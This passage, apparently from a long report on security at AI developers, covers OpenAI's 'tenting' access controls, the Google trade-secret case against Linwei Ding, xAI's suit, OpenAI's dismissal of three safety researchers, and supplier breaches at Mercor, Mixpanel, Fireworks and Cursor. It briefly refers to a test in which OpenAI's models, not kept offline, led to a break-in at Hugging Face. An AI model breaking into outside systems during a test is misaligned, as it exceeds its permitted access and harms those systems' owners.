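In July 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people close to OpenAI, that the company had overhauled its security. OpenAI had been strengthening its defences since 2024 and moved faster after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reported that the company told the Financial Times it was not responding to any particular breach.

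The change most relevant to the 2023 intrusion is "tenting", a form of least privilege that gives employees information only about projects they are cleared for. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, team members could discuss it only with colleagues who also had clearance, according to The Decoder. Under this system, an intruder who took over one employee's account should see little beyond that person's projects, whereas the forum accessed in 2023 apparently covered much of the company's latest work.

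SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that OpenAI uses fingerprint checks at sensitive laboratories and keeps internal systems off the internet unless someone approves a connection. OpenAI also isolated some systems from outside networks entirely. These measures make it harder to copy model weights out of the company. They would not prevent distillation, which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of, because anyone with an ordinary account can collect ChatGPT's answers.

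In March 2025 OpenAI itself announced that it had raised its maximum reward for reporting a security flaw from $20,000 to $100,000 and hired the security company SpecterOps to carry out simulated attacks on its systems. It did not publish the results, so outsiders cannot tell how much its defences had improved. But the rule about internet connections did not keep OpenAI's models offline during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

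Tenting also made it harder for teams to work together. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. OpenAI later began to grant access more selectively.

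## Employees who take or share secrets: Google, xAI and OpenAI

OpenAI's tenting limits how much any one employee can see, but a developer still has to trust the people who need its secrets for their work. Google already had many security controls when an engineer, Linwei Ding, copied more than 1,000 confidential files about its AI computers over the course of a year. More recently, xAI accused a former engineer of taking secrets to OpenAI, and OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information.

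### What Ding copied

Ding joined Google in May 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) lists seven categories of trade secrets that he took. They covered Google's own AI chips (TPUs), its systems built from GPUs (AI chips it buys from another company), a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. None of the categories included model weights. The files would mainly help a company that already had chips and engineers, and needed to build the machines for training its models.

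Ding copied text and screenshots from internal documents into the notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google account. He did this from May 21, 2022, to May 2, 2023. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. They argued that 105 of the documents contained trade secrets.

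Ding began copying the files while he was looking for a job in China. The Wire China, which covered the trial, reported that he had a video call in May 2022 with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, and uploaded his first 129 files the same month. In June, Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800. In August, the chairman asked him to tell Rongshu's engineers about Google's internal library. Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that a person's knowledge was not, once they had left the job. He still worked at Google at the time and had uploaded nearly 600 documents.

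Ding spent five months in China from October 2022, where he met investors on Rongshu's behalf. He left Rongshu the following April and founded his own company, Zhisuan, to develop software for running large clusters of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either company. When he applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme for start-ups, he named a Google vice-president as a reference. Prosecutors said Ding had set up the vice-president's email account himself, and that he downloaded a voice-changing program the day before MiraclePlus was due to phone.

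MiraclePlus accepted Ding and took a 7% stake in Zhisuan. At MiraclePlus's investor conference in Beijing on November 24, 2023, he presented himself as one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build a computing platform with tens of thousands of chips. In one slide, he proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform.

### Why Google's controls did not catch him

According to the indictment, Google required a second login check, recorded badge scans and file transfers, used software to monitor data leaving its network, and limited the most sensitive files to staff who needed them. Prosecutors had reason to describe these controls favourably, because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to protect it.

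The software that monitored uploads missed Ding's files partly because of the way he copied them. Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, testified that the copies lacked details the software used to recognise confidential material, such as the author's name and the original folder. The software also recorded about six million events a day, so the 129 files from Ding's first upload made up about 0.002% of that day's total if each counted as one event. They would probably have stood out more if Google had compared Ding's uploads with his usual behaviour, since few engineers can have had a reason to send 129 files to a personal account in one day.

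Google also had an alert meant to notify the security team when an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their computer connected from another. Ding had a Google intern scan his badge at the California office on three days in December 2023, while he was in China looking for investment. His computer's network address should have revealed that he was elsewhere, but The Wire China reported that Google failed to flag the mismatch. The intern testified that employees often scanned badges for one another after Google ordered staff back to the office that year. If so, the alert may have produced too many false alarms for anyone to take each one seriously.

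Another control should have automatically limited Ding's network access while he was in China, but he uploaded files from Google's network on December 2, during the same trip.

This time Google noticed that Ding had sent 66 files to a second personal account. Some contained information about employees, so the security team suspected that he was about to leave and recruit his colleagues. An investigator, Bradley Fuller, called him by video on December 8 at 9 a.m. California time. Ding was in China, where it was 1 a.m., and Fuller noticed that he was sitting in a very dark room. Ding said he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted all his copies of confidential material. Fuller then closed the case.

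Google could have avoided this failure more easily than the earlier ones. Spotting one careful thief among millions of transfers is hard, but by December 8 the company had a suspect and only needed to search his records. Instead it accepted his word, and it didn't find the year of earlier uploads in those records until three weeks later.

Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer that month, booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7, and resigned on December 26. Around December 29, someone outside Google told the company about his presentation at the MiraclePlus conference. The trial evidence suggests that without this tip, Google might have learned of the earlier uploads too late or never, although The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits the company with detecting the theft.

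Google suspended Ding's access to its intranet within an hour of the tip but did not lock his laptop until the next morning. By then he had deleted thousands of exported files from the laptop, though the FBI found copies in his personal account. Agents searched his home on January 6, the day before his flight.

Ding's lawyers argued that Google had not guarded the documents properly. They said more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the 105 documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The outlet's report on the closing arguments, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, said that some of the documents carried no confidentiality notice and that Google had already published some of the information in patents.

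The jury evidently thought Google's measures were reasonable, but the legal test is less demanding than the rule of least privilege, under which employees can open only what they need for their work. A document that 160,000 people can open falls short of that rule. Tighter limits would have reduced what Ding could take, but they would have made little difference to files he needed for his job. Google did deny him access to some internal documents he tried to open two days after resigning.

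### Why the espionage convictions fell

On January 29, 2026, a San Francisco jury took about three hours to convict Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official quoted in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions on August 20, less than seven months after the verdict, for lack of evidence about the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Economic espionage, unlike trade secret theft, requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. In June, Chhabria had found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to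 benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

The difficulty was mainly timing. Ding finished the uploads in spring 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies dated from that autumn and winter. In December, for example, he applied to a state-sponsored recruitment programme in Shanghai and wrote that he would help China match the best computing infrastructure elsewhere. Prosecutors argued that he could have had such a plan from the start. Chhabria told them at a hearing that it was very hard to infer what Ding had intended in April from what he did months later.

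*AI Security Priorities* describes Ding as an engineer convicted of stealing secrets to benefit China, which is therefore no longer accurate. His seven theft convictions stand, although Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

It is unclear how much harm Ding did. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he sent the files to anyone or opened them after the upload. Their experts said the documents would let a company skip much of the design work for an AI supercomputer. A defence expert found it very implausible that anyone could replicate even part of Google's system from them. Nobody is known to have tried, so the trial could not settle which side's experts were right.

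On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The maximum was ten years for each count. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gave the fine as $25,000. By October Ding was appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

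The US government continued to treat the theft as a national security matter. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reported that the government imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four Chinese investment entities on October 19. The law it used covers significant thefts of American trade secrets, so the government did not need to prove that Ding worked for China. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported that China strongly opposed the sanctions.

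### xAI's claims against Xuechen Li and OpenAI

Courts have established much less about xAI's accusations. In August 2025 the company sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on Grok, in a federal court in California. xAI alleged that Li had copied confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI, sold about $7 million of xAI shares, and admitted taking files when the company confronted him. In September Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Such an order prevents possible harm while a case continues and is not a finding that Li stole anything.

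Later that month xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired Li and other xAI employees to obtain trade secrets. OpenAI denied this and described the suit as harassment by Elon Musk. In February 2026 Lin dismissed the complaint but allowed xAI to amend it. She found that it described what former employees had done without plausibly alleging misconduct by OpenAI itself.

Neither order decided whether Li stole secrets or whether OpenAI received any. A company is not liable for theft merely because it hired someone who kept a former employer's files, so even if xAI proved its claims against Li, it would still have to show that OpenAI had encouraged the copying or knowingly used the material.

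### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three people after its investigation found that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). The Wall Street Journal identified them as the safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026), the Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

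A week later the three denied wrongdoing in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak and work in ways that had been "an integral part of working at OpenAI", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company.

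ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives the researchers' accounts. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with the evaluator METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety before its near-term interests.

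OpenAI responded on October 9 that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers' public posts give this some support. Three weeks before the dismissals, Balesni had put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%, and Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but glad that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI apparently tolerated these remarks. But a company might accept general criticism and still punish an employee for giving an outside investigator details of a particular failure.

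When Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026) appeared, OpenAI had not said what information the researchers shared or who received it. Its October 9 statement did not give more specific reasons. METR may have been the organisation mentioned in the Journal's report, but Korbak's account does not establish that. It is also unclear whether all three did the same thing, since Korbak and Balesni described different work.

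These details would largely decide who was right. If Korbak told METR things it needed for the investigation, dismissing him would look like an attempt to control the findings. If he passed on unreleased training methods that had no bearing on it, OpenAI would have a much better case. If he shared relevant information without a required approval, OpenAI could be right that he broke a rule, even if he is also right that the rule obstructed his job.

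Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 involved a similar disagreement. He had shared a document with outsiders after removing a detail he considered sensitive. Employees who decide for themselves what is safe to share may misjudge the risk, especially if they don't know everything a competitor could combine with the information. But if the company alone decides after the fact, employees cannot know beforehand what might get them fired.

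### Why controls on insiders can silence warnings

Ding took documents in bulk for his own company and lied about it. The OpenAI researchers say they shared information as part of their safety work, and OpenAI's public statements do not accuse them of seeking money or helping a rival. If their account is accurate, the moral difference between the cases is large. The security risks are harder to distinguish, because an intruder can still steal information from a well-intentioned safety organisation, as a thief stole a key from METR.

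Monitoring software also cannot detect motives. Sending an internal report to a lawyer may leave almost the same log entry as sending it to a competitor. A developer that blocks both transfers stops whistleblowers as well as thieves, while one that allows but records them can identify the whistleblower later. Even an anonymous reporting channel offers little protection if a complaint relies on a document that only four people opened and their managers can look up the names.

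Tenting reduces what an insider can steal, but it also leaves fewer colleagues able to recognise a danger. A researcher who sees only one project may not realise that a worrying test result has also turned up in another. Outside evaluators depend even more on candid employees, because they often do not know which records to ask for. A developer that reviews every message its staff send to evaluators can remove anything embarrassing, but without any review, staff could easily pass on secrets.

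Google could have done much of what it needed to in Ding's case without discouraging anyone from raising a safety concern. For example, it could have checked why his badge and computer were on different continents, or searched his past uploads once it suspected him. Stricter limits on copying model weights would also do little harm to whistleblowers, who rarely need to hand over the weights to show that a model is dangerous. Rules about what employees may say to outsiders are more likely to discourage whistleblowers, as is monitoring that lets managers see who has complained.

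### What whistleblower law protects

Under American law, protection for sharing a trade secret depends more on who receives it and for what purpose than on whether the person sharing it means well. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, people are not liable for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. They may also include it in a court filing made under seal. Ding could not have used this protection because he sent the files to himself, and an employee who shares a secret with a private evaluator without permission could not use it either, even to warn of a serious danger.

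The act also requires a suspected violation of law. A developer may break no law by training a model that its own staff consider dangerous, so the act might not cover a person who reports it to the government.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It protects employees of frontier developers whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report activities they have reasonable cause to believe pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if those activities are legal. Developers may not retaliate or use confidentiality policies to prevent such reports, and the largest developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

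The California act protects a safety researcher who reports a danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the researcher or the power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not by itself protect a conversation with an outside evaluator such as METR, even if the developer invited the evaluator in.

The European Union's whistleblower directive goes further in that it can protect people who publicly disclose breaches of EU law in specified areas, if earlier reports brought no appropriate action or if they reasonably believe the public faces imminent danger. But it doesn't give employees a general right to share information with safety organisations.

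Employees who talk to evaluators must therefore rely mainly on their employer's permission. A written agreement could make that permission more reliable by naming the staff who may answer an evaluator's questions and the subjects that need separate approval, such as customer data or training methods. It could also send disputes to someone who does not report to the managers under review. A developer could still dismiss a researcher who ignored these limits, but it would have to cite a rule the researcher could have read beforehand.

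## Breaches at suppliers: Mercor, Mixpanel and Fireworks

AI developers have much less control over the outside companies that hold their data than over their own employees. In November 2025 an attacker copied details of OpenAI's users from Mixpanel, an analytics company. In March 2026 criminals took data from Mercor, which produces training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In October 2026 Fireworks, which runs and trains AI models for other businesses, had two breaches that also affected its customers.

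### How a security scanner led to Mercor

Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to help produce the data that developers use to improve their models. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the three-year-old company was worth $10 billion. Mercor used LiteLLM, a free library that connects programs to AI services. Programmers and automated systems downloaded LiteLLM about 97 million times a month, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

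The attack began when a criminal group called TeamPCP tampered with another free program, Trivy, which checks software for known security flaws. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in the automated system that built and published new versions of their library, and the tampered copy gave the attackers the publishing credentials.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, named three weaknesses that made this possible. LiteLLM had not "pinned" Trivy to one known version, so its system downloaded the tampered one. Every step of the process ran in the same environment, so the scanner could read passwords that only the publishing step needed. Those passwords also stayed valid for a long time. If the developers had followed the rule of least privilege, giving each step only the access it needed, the tampered scanner could not have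 stolen the publishing passwords.

At 10:39 UTC on March 24, 2026, the attackers put a poisoned version of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and soon added a second. They did not change LiteLLM's source code on GitHub, so inspecting it there would not have revealed the malicious code. The first version ran its malicious code when a program loaded the affected part of LiteLLM. The second ran whenever Python started on the machine, even for programs that did not use LiteLLM. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), both versions searched for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

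The company FutureSearch was the first to alert PyPI, which blocked the poisoned versions after about 40 minutes. FutureSearch wrote in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the project owner's account had closed the public GitHub discussion of the problem while hundreds of bots flooded it with comments. It concluded that the attackers had very likely taken over the LiteLLM author's accounts.

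Forty minutes was long enough to reach many victims. LiteLLM had 97 million downloads a month, an average of about 90,000 every 40 minutes, although many of those would be repeats or requests for older versions. Mercor called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor later gave the number as more than 2,500 (*LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide*, 2026). The attack did not affect customers who used LiteLLM's official ready-made package, because its makers had pinned every library in it to a specific version.

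### What the attackers took from Mercor

Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to its experts dated June 25, confirmed that an intruder had accessed some of the company's systems between March 24 and 30 and downloaded personal information. Mercor offered the people affected two years of free credit monitoring. It called LiteLLM a "code scanning tool" in the letter, apparently confusing it with Trivy.

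Mercor wrote that it had "quickly detected and blocked the activity", but by Mercor's own dates the intruder may have had access for six days after PyPI blocked the poisoned versions. Stolen credentials can still work after the malicious program that took them is removed. LiteLLM told affected users to replace every credential on their machines immediately. It is unclear how soon Mercor did this, or whether the intruder had already created another way in.

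Lapsus$, an older criminal group known for extortion, claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of data from Mercor. Nolan reported that the group published samples that appeared to include internal messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Researchers at Wiz believed that TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$, which would explain how TeamPCP's malware led to an extortion attempt by Lapsus$. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about the claims.

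The Next Web presented the four-terabyte figure as Mercor's finding, but attributed the breakdown to court filings and the hackers. It listed 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* gave the attackers' claim as "hundreds of gigabytes". Four terabytes would take about nine hours to copy over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection, so the larger figure is feasible. But Lapsus$ was auctioning the data, so it had a reason to exaggerate.

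Mercor later said that "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. The company said it had no evidence that anyone had used the data for fraud. The plaintiff in the first lawsuit alleged that more than 40,000 people were exposed. That would be less than 1% of the experts, so both claims could be right.

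### How Mercor's customers and contractors responded

Frontier developers worried more about what Mercor knew of their training methods than about the personal data. The Next Web, citing Wired, reported that the breach may have exposed how several developers chose and labelled their data. Nobody has shown that a rival obtained this material, but outsiders reportedly used information from the breach to find Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model.

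By April 4 Meta had paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI said it was investigating but did not pause its projects. Anthropic had not commented publicly on its exposure. Meta later ended the relationship after a security review, according to Teiss. Mercor said the breach had a limited effect on customers' data because many customers run the work on their own platforms, and that it had given each customer the findings that concerned them. So outsiders cannot tell whether Meta left because it had lost more than OpenAI or because it was more cautious.

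Lisa Gill filed the first proposed class action over the Mercor breach on April 1, alleging that the company had failed to protect people's data adequately. Bindley (2026) reported in The Wall Street Journal that Mercor soon faced at least seven such suits. The plaintiffs said the breach had exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. In one case, according to HR Dive, they asked the court to make Mercor cover people's costs of preventing and recovering from fraud.

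Some of the lawsuits also challenge Mercor's ordinary business practices. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* describes allegations that the company monitored contractors' computers, shared the results with clients and used interview recordings to train AI models. Mercor called the claims speculative and said it complied with all relevant laws. Keeping recordings and screenshots means a breach can expose more data, including images of people's faces, which they cannot change as they would a password.

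### What Mixpanel knew about OpenAI's users

The Mixpanel breach was smaller. OpenAI used Mixpanel to study how programmers used the website where they manage their access to its models. Mixpanel said that on November 8, 2025, it detected a campaign of deceptive text messages. The next day it learned that an attacker had got into part of its systems and exported customer data. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, and on November 25 it gave OpenAI a copy of the affected data. OpenAI published a notice about the breach the next day.

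The exported data may have included users' names, email addresses, approximate locations, browsers, operating systems and account numbers, according to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025). It did not include conversations, passwords, API keys or payment details. The main risk was phishing, in which a criminal sends a message to trick someone into giving up a password. Including a programmer's name and real OpenAI account number could make such a message more credible.

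OpenAI first said that the breach affected users of its API. On December 19 it added that a limited number of ChatGPT users were also involved, because they had submitted help requests or logged in to its website for programmers. It said it had identified and notified these users along with the others, and that only its public description had been incomplete. The notice did not include the number of people affected.

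OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, began wider security reviews of its suppliers and raised its requirements for them. It stressed that "this was not a breach of OpenAI's systems". That is accurate, but OpenAI had chosen what data to send Mixpanel. A company can count visits and follow a user's path through a website using a random number instead of a name and email address. If OpenAI had done this and kept the list matching numbers to people to itself, the attacker would have learned much less about whom to deceive.

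### The two Fireworks breaches

On October 6, 2026, Fireworks discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. The intruder had reached API keys and other secrets that customers stored for model evaluation jobs. In its first public notice, on October 9, Fireworks said it had no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets.

The company revised this a month later. Investigators from the security company Palo Alto Networks found that the intruder had also obtained account and billing information, though not card numbers. For some accounts the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a republished Bloomberg article. An early notice may report "no evidence" only because the investigation is incomplete.

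If the intruder copied the incomplete models, this was a theft of private model weights, unlike the LLaMA and Miqu leaks, which began with authorised recipients. It is unclear whose models they were or how well they would work. Businesses use Fireworks to adapt existing models to their own needs, so the weights may not have come from a frontier developer.

The second breach began on October 23, when attackers got into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's research and development machines. The next day they moved from the provider to those machines and ran their own program, which gave them more customer data. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. Fireworks detected the intrusion the same day, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the company's revised notice.

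Fireworks linked the October attacks to "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal access to AI models and resell it while the victim pays the bill. Greig cited Google investigators who, in other cases, had seen fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day. Fireworks has not explained how the attackers first got its credentials. It cancelled many of its credentials, restricted connections between its systems and temporarily stopped letting customers upload and download datasets themselves.

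### How the Fireworks breaches reached its customers

Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, used Fireworks partly to classify conversations with its AI assistant, so that customers could see how their staff used it. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks told Notion on November 2 that attackers had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be artificial test data. Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning and deleted everything it had stored with Fireworks on November 4. On November 6 Fireworks warned that real customer data might be involved, and on November 8 it confirmed which data was involved.

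Notion found that the data included chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of its customers' workspaces. Most transcripts did not include the user's or workspace's name, which made it harder for a thief to connect a conversation with a company. But the text of a conversation can still identify people, and Notion advised affected customers to replace any passwords they had pasted into their chats. The data was deleted on November 4, which could protect only against later intrusions.

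The coding company Cursor suffered a longer chain of intrusions. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* reports that an attacker obtained a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks. The key gave access to records of past sessions with Cursor's coding assistant, mostly from 2025, according to CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026). The attacker could read these records but not change them. Some contained other credentials, which the attacker used to enter more of Cursor's systems.

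On October 29 the attacker replaced Anthropic's Claude Code extension with a malicious copy in Cursor's marketplace, where programmers download add-ons. The copy stayed there for about 11 hours and could give the attacker lasting remote access to a programmer's computer. As many as 5,000 developers were exposed, according to *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026). Most of them had probably never dealt with Fireworks.

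Cursor accepted more responsibility than companies often do when a supplier is breached. It said the incident involved "data we stored and shared, credentials we issued, and systems we operate". Fireworks lost the first key, but that key gave access to records in which Cursor had left other keys.

The Uber breach affected people outside the technology industry. It exposed the drivers' licence records of more than 149,000 Uber users, according to *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026). Uber had set up a cloud storage environment where its supplier could work with the data. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), a security engineer's comparison of the companies' notices, reports that an attacker read the data on October 7 with the supplier's valid credentials and that Uber's alerts did not go off.

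Fireworks told Uber on October 9, and Uber cut the connection the same day. If these dates are right, the attacker read the licences a day after Fireworks discovered the misuse of its credentials. An immediate warning might have prevented the loss, although Fireworks may not yet have known which customers were at risk. A former Uber driver sued Fireworks on November 17, alleging that its safeguards were inadequate for such sensitive data (Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach*, 2026).

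David cautions that no company has confirmed that a single intrusion caused the losses at Notion, Cursor and Uber. Each company traces its incident to Fireworks, but the two October breaches may have affected them differently.

### Poisoned packages at OpenAI

Installing software can expose a developer just as sending out data can. On March 31, 2026, a week after the LiteLLM attack, hackers took over a programmer's account and published two infected versions of axios, a web request library that Claude Code depends on. Google linked the wider campaign to a North Korean group, according to *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026), published by the news site Axios, which is unrelated to the library.

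OpenAI's system for signing its Mac apps downloaded and ran one of the infected versions. A Mac checks an app's digital signature to confirm who made it, so anyone who stole OpenAI's signing certificate could make a malicious program look like a genuine copy of ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) that the attackers had probably not obtained the certificate, because of the order in which the steps ran. It replaced the certificate anyway, asked Apple to help block new apps signed with the old one, and told users to update by May 8.

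OpenAI attributed the incident to a misconfiguration. Its system referred to a piece of outside software by a label that the software's owner can point to different code at any time. It should have used a commit hash, which always refers to the same code. The system also had no minimum waiting period before it installed newly published packages.

A company that waited 24 hours before installing new releases would have avoided both March attacks, because the poisoned LiteLLM versions were available for about 40 minutes and the infected axios versions for about three hours. A waiting period also delays urgent security fixes unless staff can make exceptions. It works only if somebody discovers the malicious code during the wait.

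OpenAI had begun to introduce such controls when it was hit again. *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (OpenAI, 2026), published on May 13, confirmed that malware from another free library had infected two employees' computers. *OpenAI hit by supply chain attack linked to malicious TanStack packages* (Paganini, 2026) reports that TeamPCP, the group behind the LiteLLM attack, distributed 84 malicious packages this time. The two computers did not yet have the new settings, which would have stopped the download.

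The malware reached some of OpenAI's internal source code and took a limited number of credentials. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had misused them, accessed user data or altered its products. But the affected code repositories contained the signing certificates for its Windows, Mac, iPhone and Android apps, so OpenAI replaced those too. Mac users had to update again by June 12. OpenAI would not have needed this second replacement if it had kept the certificates in a separate store that ordinary employees' computers could not open.

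### Why a developer cannot see or fix a supplier's weakness

A developer can send a supplier a questionnaire, ask for an auditor's certificate or write security duties into the contract. It usually can't search the supplier's network for an intruder, because the supplier owns the machines and the logs. An annual audit would not have caught a malicious software package that existed for 40 minutes.

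A developer can also be exposed by a weakness several companies down its supply chain. Meta hired Mercor, Mercor used LiteLLM and LiteLLM used Trivy, so Meta's exposure depended on a program it may not have known its supplier relied on. In October, the weak point was a cloud provider that Fireworks's customers had not chosen. A developer that finds such a problem has no authority to fix it. It can press its own supplier for a fix or stop using that supplier, as Meta did with Mercor and OpenAI did with Mixpanel, but neither step recovers the stolen data.

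When an intruder has the supplier's credentials, the developer's monitoring may not detect the intrusion. At Uber, the activity appeared as a familiar account reading files it was allowed to read. The developer then has to wait for the supplier to tell it what happened. OpenAI received the affected data 16 days after Mixpanel discovered the intrusion, and Notion first heard from Fireworks nine days after the second breach.

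Suppliers that store credentials for many customers are especially attractive targets because one intrusion can give attackers access to accounts at hundreds of other companies. In May 2026, Braintrust, which helps companies monitor their AI systems, told customers to replace their keys after attackers got into one of its cloud accounts (Paganini, 2026, *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks*).

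### Limiting what a supplier can lose

The most reliable protection is to give suppliers less data. Mixpanel did not need names to count visits, and Cursor could have removed passwords from its records before sharing them. Deleting old data also helps. Most of Cursor's exposed records were at least nine months old at the time of the attack. If Cursor had kept them for only 90 days, the stolen key would have given access to far fewer records.

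By default, Fireworks does not store the prompts that customers' programs send to models or the responses they receive, and it has found no evidence that attackers obtained either. But this policy did not cover datasets that customers had uploaded or keys they had stored, so a customer who relied on it alone could still have both stolen.

Developers should also restrict each supplier's credentials. David recommends limiting every key to the data the supplier needs and accepting it only from approved network addresses, so that a thief who copied the key to another computer could not use it. The address restriction would not stop an attacker working inside the supplier's machines, as happened in the second Fireworks breach. To handle such an attack, the developer needs an alert for when a key reads an unusual amount of data, and a way to disconnect the supplier within minutes. David advises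 companies to practise disconnecting suppliers in advance.

When a developer divides work among several suppliers, none of them knows its whole training plan, but more companies can suffer a breach. Dividing work makes more sense for training methods than for personal data, because a thief gains most from seeing how the methods fit together, while each stolen personal record is harmful by itself.

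Some suppliers need sensitive access to do their work. Mercor's experts have to know what kind of answer the customer wants, and a testing firm such as Irregular has to use a model to test it. In these cases the developer can keep the material on its own machines and let the supplier's staff log in to work there. The developer then holds the logs and can close each account when the project ends. The supplier's employees can still photograph a screen or lose a password, but someone who breaks into the supplier's systems won't find a complete copy of the developer's files there.

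## Outsiders who reached restricted models: Claude Mythos Preview and the evaluator METR

Some contractors and testers need to use a model before the public can. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group on the chat service Discord had been using Claude Mythos Preview with the help of a contractor's access. Anthropic had opened the model only to chosen organisations. In August the evaluator METR disclosed that someone had stolen one of its keys in March and used about $600,000 worth of AI services. In May, attackers had also searched its systems for weaknesses.

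### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, less than two weeks after the company's publicly accessible content store revealed the model's existence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its tests, has the same date and calls Mythos Preview the company's most capable model so far.

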